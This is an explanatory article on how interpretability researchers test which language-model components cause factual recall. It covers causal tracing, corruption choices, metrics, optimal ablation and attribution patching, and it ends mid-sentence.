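# Testing whether components found by attribution cause factual recall across language models

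## What it means for a model component to support factual recall

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a GPT-style model answers "Seattle". The prompt does not name the city, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Factual recall means completing a subject and a relation with the right object in this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside such networks, try to find which parts of the model are responsible for this recall. They have several ways to score these parts, which range from whole layers to single neurons. The scores are hard to interpret because a part can be active during recall, or can push the output towards "Seattle", without the model depending on it for the answer.

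### Facts as test material

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents each fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In the paper's example, s is the Space Needle, r is location in a city, and o is Seattle. The prompt expresses s and r, and the experimenter measures how strongly the model predicts o.

Prompts of this kind usually come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for the same work. It has 21,919 records, with 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects. It draws on ParaRel, an older collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates, whose subjects and objects all have WikiData entries. Putting "LeBron James" before the template "plays the sport of" makes a prompt. Each record also holds a false object, rewordings of the prompt, and prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the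 true object, because the dataset was originally meant to test whether someone could overwrite one fact without damaging others. Recall experiments can ignore most of this extra material. For example, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) joined a subject and a relation ("Honus Wagner" and "professionally plays the sport of") for the model to complete with "baseball".

Experimenters first filter the prompts, because a model cannot recall a fact it never learned. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) continue the templates, and kept the texts in which it named the right object before any other capitalised word. They drew 1,000 of these at random. On these known facts, the model gave the right token an average probability of only 27.0%, so damaging the model can lower that probability by at most 27 percentage points on average.

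### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part, and m(l) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Researchers call h the residual stream. Across all layers, the final vector equals the initial one plus every attention and MLP output. The equation omits the normalisation steps that rescale the vector. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification. Because the final vector is a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one term and let the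 rest of the computation run.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head compares that position with itself and all earlier ones, weights each one, and adds the weighted mixture of their information to the residual stream. Heads therefore move information between tokens. Details vary between models (in Llama 3's grouped-query attention, for instance, several heads share some of their inputs), but the update has the same form. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values in between are the activations of the layer's neurons.

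These rules limit how the model can predict "Seattle". Tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so an MLP layer at the last token of "Space Needle" computes its output without access to the relation, "is in the city of". The prediction comes from the vector at the last token of the prompt, "of". An MLP output at the subject can therefore reach the prediction only if attention heads in later layers move it to that token.

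At that last token, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often track the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one ("Seattle" minus "Paris"), because components add to logits fairly directly. The effect on a probability depends on its starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same logit gain of 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

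### Involved in what sense?

Suppose a researcher reports that an MLP layer is involved in recalling where the Space Needle is. This could mean that the layer's activity correlates with the answer, that its output points towards the answer, or that changing the layer changes the answer.

The usual evidence for correlation is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the city a landmark is in, from a component's activations. If the probe does well on landmarks outside its training data, the activations contain information about the city. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn against concluding more than this. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the property.

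A researcher can check whether an output points towards the answer by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much it adds to the "Seattle" logit. For a component at the last token, this requires only an ordinary run and gives the component's direct contribution exactly, provided the normalisation stays fixed. It leaves out any effect the output has through later components. It is also a poor guide to components at the subject, because their outputs are not part of the final sum at "of". Their direct contribution to the prediction is therefore zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on them.

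Only an intervention can show whether changing a component changes the model's answer. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, an average, or its output on another prompt, lets the model finish, and compares the result with the ordinary run. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next, and probes provide evidence only on the lowest. An intervention supports the claim that this change to this component affects the answer on these prompts, but it does not show that the component is *the* mechanism of recall or that the effect will appear on untested prompts.

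A layer's direct contribution to the model's answer is a weak guide to what the model loses without that layer. McGrath and colleagues compared the two on CounterFact prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model. For every attention and MLP layer at the last token, they computed the direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they swapped in the layer's output from 15 other prompts and recorded how far that logit moved. The two measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger than the effect of the swap, because later layers made up for part of the loss. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that follow.

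Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often offered measures such as ablation effects (the change in output after removing a component) as causal support without stating those assumptions. Two human coders repeated the exercise on a sample of 30 and found the same tendency, although the exact counts varied with the coding rules. The assumptions matter even for ablation effects, which come from interventions, because "changing the component" can refer to two opposite experiments that can give opposite results.

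### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. With M as a measure of performance, such as the probability of "Seattle":

necessity = 1 − M(component removed) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything else disabled) / M(intact model)

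Suppose an intact model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60. If removing one MLP layer lowers the probability to 0.15, the layer's necessity is 0.75. If the probability is 0.06 when only that layer still works normally, the layer's sufficiency is 0.10, which is consistent with a necessity of 0.75.

Many experiments use a milder test of sufficiency than disabling every other component. Researchers damage the information about the subject, restore one component's original activation, let later components run as usual, and check whether the answer returns. Causal tracing is the best-known version of this test. The restored activation also carries the results of all the undamaged layers that fed it in the original run, which makes some successes trivial. As Meng and colleagues note, restoring the last vector at the last token fully recovers the original prediction, but this does not show where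 the fact came from.

A component can also be necessary for reasons that aren't specific to recall. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that, on a prompt about a landmark, the activations also carry the information that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location. Removing a component that handles either could stop the model from answering "Seattle" and impair much else that it does. Necessity is therefore evidence about recall only if removing the component harms other tasks less.

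### Two toy circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit of three components to show how the two tests can give different results. A and B both feed C, and only C connects to the output. A and B both carry the right signal in the clean run, but neither does in the corrupted run, where the prompt names a different subject.

C may need the signal from only one of A and B, as when two attention heads both copy the city to the last token. If a researcher removes A from the clean run, B still supplies the signal and the model still answers "Seattle". The same happens if the researcher removes only B, so someone who removes components one at a time concludes that neither matters. But restoring either one alone in the corrupted run fully recovers the answer.

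If C instead requires both signals, as it might if A supplied information about the subject and B about the relation, then removing either one from the clean run destroys the answer. Restoring only one to the corrupted run recovers nothing, because the other is still wrong.

In all these experiments, the circuit ends up with one component working and the other not. Removal experiments compare this state with the intact circuit, while restoration experiments compare it with the fully broken one.

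Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, draw a circuit that contains both arrangements and adds up their outputs. Give each working pair one point, so that the intact circuit scores 2 and the corrupted one 0:

| Components | Arrangement | Loss when one is removed | Gain when one is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | both required | 1 | 0 |
| A3, A4 | either is enough | 0 | 1 |

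The rankings are opposites, so anyone who ran only one test would discard half of the circuit, and which half would depend on the test. The tests agree when the components are additive, meaning that each contributes the same amount whatever the other does. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that both tests find every member of an additive group, but only removal finds every member of a both-required group, and only restoration finds every member of an either-is-enough group.

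They also looked for such groups in GPT-2 small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They sorted the connections between components by which test had found them, then cut one or two connections into the same component. In both-required groups, cutting one did about as much harm as cutting two, while in additive groups, cutting two did much more. In either-is-enough groups, cutting one made little difference, but this partly follows from the sorting, which put a connection in that group only if the removal test had missed it. The other two results are better evidence that trained models contain these structures. But they come from one small model and a task whose answer appears in the prompt, so they do not show how common each arrangement is in factual recall.

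The obvious remedy is to test components in combination, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. GPT-2 XL has 96 attention and MLP layers, which make 4,560 pairs and 2^96 possible sets, even without counting individual heads. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is also rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

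### Attribution, causal weight and other models

Even testing components one at a time takes at least one model run per component, so researchers studying large models often start with attribution scores, which they compute from activations or gradients without altering the component. If high-scoring components contribute causally to recall, removing them should make the model fail to answer "Seattle" more often than removing a comparable random set would, or restoring them should bring the answer back. The toy circuits show that no single score can predict both effects in every case, so a claim that attribution "works" has to specify which intervention's effect the scores predict. Barez and colleagues recommend testing the scores directly by correlating them with measured intervention effects.

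A finding about factual recall in one model may not hold in others. Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using CounterFact prompts and 17 models in all. It describes every model with the same update equation, so the same tests apply to each. It is less clear what would count as the same result in two models. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16, so their layers cannot be matched by number, and two heads with the same number in separately trained models may have nothing in common. A finding can carry over only in terms that both models share, such as the kind of component, the token position and the rough depth in the stack. Each new model also needs its own interventions, because an intervention provides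 evidence only about the conditions under which it was tested.

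## Locating components by restoring their activations

Causal tracing tests which activations can restore the right answer when the model has lost information about the subject. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and their experiments produced the best-known claim about factual recall, that GPT-style models do it in middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues still uses causal tracing as the representative example of causal methods.

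### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the experimenter saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer). The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The embeddings of "is in downtown" are unchanged, so the model loses information about the subject but keeps the relation.

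The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one token and one layer, the experimenter overwrites the residual stream with the vector from the clean run, then lets the later computation proceed. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that one vector carried enough information to produce the answer while the rest of the subject stayed corrupted. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a heatmap. This takes many runs, because GPT-2 XL has 384 such vectors for an eight-token prompt, and Meng and colleagues repeated each trace with ten samples of noise.

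They define two quantities, both differences in the probability of the right object:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, and that restoring one vector raises it to 0.60. (These numbers are hypothetical; Stanford NLP's coding tutorial *Causal Tracing (ROME)* shows 0.976 for the clean prompt.) The indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.001 = 0.599. The total effect is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922, so the restoration recovers 0.599 / 0.922, or about 65% of the probability lost to the noise. This fraction helps when comparing facts with different total effects. An indirect effect of 0.05 would be negligible here, but it would be half of the total effect for a fact whose probability fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

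### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced their 1,000 known facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise cut the right token's average probability from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoration helped most at the last prompt token in the last layers, unsurprisingly, and at the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring a single residual vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average.

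To see whether attention or MLP layers were responsible, they restored the outputs of each kind separately. Restoring one layer's output generally did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time:

| Restored activations | Token | Average indirect effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual vector, layer 15 | last of subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | last of subject | 6.6 | 35% |
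| Ten attention outputs | last of subject | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | last of prompt | about 8 | 43% |

The first row can't be compared fairly with the others because a residual vector combines the attention and MLP outputs of every layer up to that point. The 6.6 points also come from a block covering about a fifth of the model's layers, not from a single MLP layer.

Results vary a good deal between facts, which the averages don't show. When Meng and colleagues picked the best block of MLP outputs for each fact separately, restoring it raised the answer's probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%. The best fixed location reached only 15.0%. Some of this gap comes from the selection, since the best of several hundred results will always beat an average. But some facts clearly depend on other tokens. The decisive activations were at "Windows" for "Windows Media Player",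 and at "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric".

The same two sites appeared in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although the layers with the largest effects differed. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token than in GPT-2.

### Severing the MLP layers

A restored vector at the subject token can help because MLP layers above it may process it further, or because attention heads may carry it unchanged to the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate these two routes. They recorded the MLP outputs at the subject token in the corrupted run, then restored a clean vector as before while holding those outputs at their corrupted values. The MLP layers at that token could not respond to the restored information, so any remaining effect had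 to reach the answer without them.

With the MLP layers severed, restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring vectors in higher layers helped almost as much as before. Severing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. An early vector seems to help only because middle MLP layers turn it into something the model can use, and this processing seems to be complete by the higher layers. Meng and colleagues therefore hypothesised that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the last token. They then tested this hypothesis by editing MLP weights.

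Severing gives stronger evidence for the MLP layers' role than the table above because it tests the route the information takes. It cannot single out one layer, since it freezes all the MLP outputs at the token together. The frozen outputs also keep adding the values produced under noise, which may interfere with the restored signal and cause part of the lost effect. Restoring and severing don't always give the same result, either. In Qwen and DeepSeek models, Choe and colleagues found large effects from restoring early attention outputs but little loss from severing them.

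### Noise or another subject

Meng and colleagues varied the noise to check whether their results depended on its form, but every check still used noise. They found the same pattern with uniform noise, with noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and with extra noise on the token after the subject. Noise at a third of the usual strength changed the answer too little for tracing to work.

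An experimenter can instead replace the subject with another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built 145 pairs of factual prompts for this purpose, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Each prompt served as the corrupted version of its partner. GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 49.0% on this set, higher than in the original experiment.

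With noise added to the subject, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token produced a clear peak in effect around layer 16, as in the original work. With a swapped subject, the peak nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject, and the contrast held for both probability and logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise to embeddings does more than remove information. The model never received such embeddings in training, so they may disrupt its normal computation. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In ordinary runs, three attention heads that copy names to the output placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" made "John" the right answer, and the heads'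 attention switched to it. Adding noise to the same token instead left their attention split between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that influence which name is copied. This fully recovered the logit difference after the swap but only about half of it (0.49) after the noise. The evidence is tentative, as they acknowledge, and does not concern factual recall.

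A swap also removes less information. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji are both landmarks, so an MLP layer that represents "landmark" may produce much the same output in both runs, and restoring it then changes little. Noise can destroy that shared information too. The missing peak therefore doesn't prove that the original one was an artefact, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it was. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, they found that swaps gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. Their result does weaken the claim that recall is concentrated in a narrow band of middle MLP layers, because the degree of concentration depends on how the input is corrupted. They recommend swaps wherever suitable pairs exist.

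### Probability or logit difference

The choice of measure can change the ranking of components too. In the Space Needle example, suppose that "Paris" holds all the remaining probability in every run. The logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris" is then ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "Seattle". It is 2.48 in the clean run and −6.91 in the corrupted run. Compare the earlier restoration with a weaker one:

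| Probability of "Seattle" after restoration | Share of probability recovered | Share of logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 42% |

A component that supplies part of the evidence for "Seattle" may barely move its probability, but it gets credit in the logit difference.

This affects the claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token in GPT-2 XL, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the sum at the last subject token by the sum at the middle subject tokens:

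| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measured by probability, restoring the last subject token has by far the largest effect. Measured by logit difference, the last token leads only slightly when the subject is swapped, and the middle tokens have a larger total effect when noise is added. Compared with noise, swapping the subject flattened the peak across layers but put more emphasis on the last token, so neither corruption gives a map that is sharper across both layers and tokens.

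Probability can also hide components that push against the right answer. Restoring one of these in a corrupted run should lower the answer's probability, but if the corruption has already reduced that probability to 0.001, it can fall by at most 0.001, and the component looks irrelevant. On the prompts about Mary and John, a swap left the right name with a probability of 0.03, and Zhang and Nanda, using probability, missed one of two heads known to oppose the right answer. Logit difference revealed both heads, and they recommend it as the standard measure. It requires a specific wrong answer for comparison, which swapping the subject provides ("Kyoto" for the Eiffel Tower) but adding noise does not.

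### One layer or a window

The MLP result of Meng and colleagues relied on restoring ten layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. If the layers contributed independently, the two results would match. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single MLP layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

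The layers in a window may together complete a computation that none of them can do alone. Restoring a window also blocks more of the corrupted information. When only one output is restored, the layers just above it still respond to the noise and add damaged outputs of their own. A peak plotted at layer 17 therefore reflects the joint effect of the layers around it and is not evidence that layer 17 itself is special, which matters when choosing a single layer to study or edit. Zhang and Nanda suggest starting with single layers and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

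### The least harmful replacement

Swapping subjects requires well-matched pairs, which are unavailable for many tasks. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose an alternative that doesn't require pairs. They observe that replacing an activation deletes information the model needed and can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, zeros or noise might make the prompt resemble a different one, or nothing in the training data. Only the harm from deletion reflects how important the component was.

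Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M with the component set to a, M intact) ]

Here M is the model, L measures how far the altered output is from the original, and E averages over the task's prompts. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular prompt. Li and Janson search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average activation.

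Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest average loss, and no other replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less harm on average. Zeros and averages are also constants, so they cannot do less harm. Replacing the activation with one from a random prompt amounts to drawing a constant at random each time, and the average loss over those draws cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any extra harm from these methods must therefore be spoofing, which can account for most of the total. On prompts about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component caused 11.1% of the loss from zeros, 33.0% of the loss from averages and 17.7% of the loss from random activations.

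For causal tracing, Li and Janson replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a constant. They chose the constant to minimize how far the right answer's probability falls below its original value when the component's clean activation is restored. They used 60% of their prompts to fit the constant and the rest for testing. On the test prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant lowers the probability further because it removes the subject completely, while noisy embeddings still carry traces of it.

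They report the share of the lost probability that a restoration recovers, so their percentages are not comparable with the percentage points in Meng and colleagues' results. For windows of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt, the maps differed as follows:

| Attention layers restored | Noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best window | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30–34) |
| Average of windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

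Tracing with noise spreads small effects across many layers, while tracing with the constant concentrates the effect in a few. At the subject's tokens, noise gave slightly positive values for windows of nine attention layers anywhere from layer 0 to layer 30. With the constant, the large values fell in layers 0–5 and 25–30. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 also each recovered more than 8% when restored alone with the constant, so detecting an effect no longer required restoring a window of layers.

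This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and Nanda, who got their sharpest peaks from noise. They studied MLP layers at the subject, while Li and Janson's contrasts all concern attention layers. Optimal ablation gives stronger evidence that a few late attention layers bring the answer to the last token, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the MLP peak. The fitted constant is the least disruptive input of its kind, but like noise, it is not a real subject and did not appear in training.

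### Tracing several components together

All of these experiments restore either one component or a block of neighbours, so they miss components in distant layers that matter only in combination. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for sets of components instead. They also reverse the intervention by inserting corrupted activations into the clean run. For facts, they try to find the set of limited size whose corruption most lowers the probability of the right answer.

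They first checked whether effects simply add up. With ℓ as the effect of corrupting a set of components, the interaction between components i and j is:

interaction = ℓ(i and j together) − ℓ(i alone) − ℓ(j alone)

If two components contribute independently, their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. This was tested in GPT-2 small for all pairs among 36 attention heads and all pairs among the 12 MLP layers, using prompts that measure gender bias, such as whether "she" or "he" follows "The nurse said that". Some pairs had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and others had a smaller one.

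Since testing every possible set is out of the question, Yan and colleagues give each component a dial m between 0 and 1. The component then outputs a mixture:

output = (1 − m) × normal output + m × corrupted output

Gradient descent adjusts all the dials at once to minimise:

1 / (1 + ℓ) + λ₁ × (sum of all m) + λ₂ × (sum of all m(1 − m))

The first term shrinks as the chosen set's effect grows. The second pushes dials towards 0, which keeps the set small, and the third penalises intermediate settings. All dials start at 0.5, and the penalties grow during the search. After each pass through the data, the method selects the components whose dials are above 0.5 and stops when the set is small enough.

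The obvious alternative is to test every component separately and select the highest scorers. A greedy search takes interactions into account by adding one component at a time and retesting all the others after each addition. When each method selected 10% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium on one gender-bias dataset, the heads chosen by separate testing had an effect of 0.191, compared with 0.208 for the greedy search and 0.203 for the dials. The dials were 229 times as fast as the greedy search. So for heads on this task, ignoring interactions reduced the effect by less than a tenth.

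The differences were far larger for MLP layers, including on factual recall. Yan and colleagues used 200 CounterFact facts with GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from GPT-2. Their components were the individual coordinates of each MLP layer's output, 768 per layer, which they call neurons. In DistilGPT2, the results were:

| Share of coordinates corrupted | Highest separate scores | Joint search |
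|---|---|---|
| up to 5% | 24.77 | 62.22 |
| up to 10% | 24.99 | 286.34 |
| up to 15% | 22.45 | 1,141.76 |

Adding more of the coordinates that scored well on their own did no further damage, while sets from the joint search kept getting more effective. This would be expected if many of the high-scoring coordinates duplicated each other's contribution. The sizes of the scores are hard to interpret because the paper defines the effect on facts as a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The reported scores do exceed 1, so they must be on some other scale. They may still rank the methods correctly, but they do not measure how much recall the model lost.

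A search for the components whose corruption does the most damage may also find components that the model needs for every task. On gender-bias prompts in GPT-2 Medium, the joint search favoured the first layer, and Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task. Yan and colleagues do not report whether corrupting their factual-recall sets leaves other abilities intact. The evidence that components interact is therefore stronger than the evidence that these particular sets recall facts.

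Searching for sets does not remove the asymmetry in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits either. A joint search can find a pair in which either component is enough, but when both are required, the penalty on set size favours leaving one out.

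## Ranking components by attribution and checking the ranking

Activation patching takes about one forward pass per component for each prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching all of them on 1,000 prompts takes more than a million runs. Testing a model's edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later component, takes far more. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and larger models have roughly a million, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, timed patching and attribution on an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 attention and MLP layers. Patching every layer for one pair of texts took about 30 minutes on one GPU, while computing attribution scores for the same layers took about 10 seconds.

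Researchers often save compute by scoring every component with an approximate attribution method and patching only those that rank highest. If the method ranks a component too low, they never patch it, so they don't notice the mistake.

### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest score is a component's direct contribution to the answer's logit, known as direct logit attribution. If u is the column of the unembedding matrix for "Seattle", the logit of "Seattle" at the last token splits into one term for the initial vector and one for each attention or MLP layer:

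logit = u · h(0) + Σ u · a(l) + Σ u · m(l)

Splitting a(l) by head gives a score for each head.

A component with a high score may contribute little to recalling the particular fact. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit of "Seattle", the correct answer, and 1.2 to that of "Paris". The head mostly raises the logits of city names in general, and favours "Seattle" over "Paris" by only 0.3. Subtracting the "Paris" column from u before multiplying removes the shared part. The score still misses any effect that passes through later components, including everything that MLP layers do at the subject.

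### Attribution patching

Gradients can include those indirect effects. The gradient of a metric M with respect to an activation describes how M would respond to a tiny change in it, after all later layers have reacted. A single backward pass computes this for every activation in the model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, multiplies the gradient by the change that a patch would make:

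estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

Here a is the component's activation in the run being patched and a′ is its activation in the other run. Two forward passes and one backward pass can score every component, including those at the subject. But the formula assumes that M changes linearly between a and a′, which is only reliable for small changes.

A one-variable example shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the model can answer only "Seattle" or "Paris", and let a be the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". The probability of "Seattle" is then sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). In the clean run a = 4, which gives a probability of 0.982. A patch lowers a by 8, to −4, and the probability falls to 0.018, so the true effect is −0.964.

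The slope of the sigmoid at a = 4 is 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.0177 × (−8) = −0.141. The probability is already close to 1 at this point, so small changes in a barely affect it, and the gradient does not reflect the steep drop at lower values of a. This is called saturation. Gradients can also overestimate effects. Starting from a = 0, the same patch gets an estimate of −2, although a probability of 0.5 cannot fall by more than 0.5.

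There are two standard repairs. One adds the second-order term of the Taylor series, ½ × (−8)² × (−0.0170) = −0.545. The other, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the whole path from 4 to −4 and is exact in the limit of many steps. Four points (3, 1, −1 and −3) already come close:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | −0.14 |
| Gradient plus second-order term | −0.69 |
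| Average gradient at four points | −0.97 |
| Average gradient over the whole path | −0.96 (exact) |

This sigmoid would not reorder the components. If each one shifts a by its own amount, the gradient gives inaccurate sizes for the effects but keeps them in order from most negative to most positive. The order changes when the saturation is inside the network, where it affects some components' routes to the output more than others'. Using the logit difference as the metric would remove the final sigmoid but not the nonlinearities inside, and in practice it helps only a little. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured an average error for a set of MLP neurons in Pythia-410M of 40.9% with either probability or log-probability, and 38.9% with logit difference.

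### Edges, paths and propagation rules

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of patching an edge from its clean to its corrupted activation. EAP-IG, the toolkit's recommended default, uses integrated gradients to reduce the saturation problem. It averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. EAP-GP replaces the straight path between those inputs with one chosen to avoid flat regions, and takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

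EAP-IG is not exact here, as it was in the one-variable example, because it moves all components towards their corrupted values at the same time, so each score includes interactions with other components. Moving one head at a time would recover that head's true effect, but Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each head of Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching would need only 1,024 forward passes, so integrating head by head makes sense as a benchmark but not as a way to save computation.

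RelP, or relevance patching, still multiplies by the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. The rules for these coefficients pass credit back through nonlinear operations even where those operations are locally flat. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP selected better edges than integrated gradients on a subject-verb agreement benchmark. The best version of RelP preserved over 80% of the model's behaviour with about 100,000 edges, a tenth of the candidate edges.

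All of these methods need a corrupted prompt, and the choice of corruption can change which components score highest. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components without one by collecting gradients over several rewordings of the same prompt and looking for the directions they share. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, their ranking did about as well as the EAP methods or better. They still tested the ranking by swapping in corrupted activations, so the corruption affects the test results though not the ranking.

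Agreement between two gradient methods is weak evidence that either is right. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two of them with ACDC, a slower method that deletes edges one after another and keeps only those whose removal changes the result. On ten prompt pairs in Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient methods shared 31% of the edges that either had selected, but each shared only 3% with ACDC. (Gradient methods don't always agree even with each other: *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found little overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits.)

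*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits with the same number of edges in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to match ACDC. The comparison favours ACDC somewhat, because ACDC checks the remaining circuit's performance after every deletion, while EAP-IG scores edges without running the circuit they form.

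### Where the error of attribution patching comes from

Zhang and Wang's main contribution is an analysis of the error itself. With δ for the change in activation, a Taylor expansion gives:

true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the sigmoid example, the second term is −0.545 and the remainder is −0.278.

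The curvature in H could come from the component or from the layers after it. An MLP neuron has a curved activation function, and some earlier corrections relied on such local properties. Zhang and Wang compared this local curvature with the curvature of the whole computation from the neuron to the output. The curvature of the whole computation was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, which were larger than those of the uncorrected estimates. They conclude that most of the error in the uncorrected estimates comes from how later layers respond to the patch.

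Their correction adds the second-order term for the whole network. The full Hessian would be enormous, but the method uses only its product with δ, which a second backward pass computes. The corrected scores take about 2.8 times as long to compute as the uncorrected ones. Computing the Hessian product for all heads in one pass, as they describe, also includes interactions between heads that patching one head at a time would leave out.

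The same quantity gives a warning signal, which they call the reliability score:
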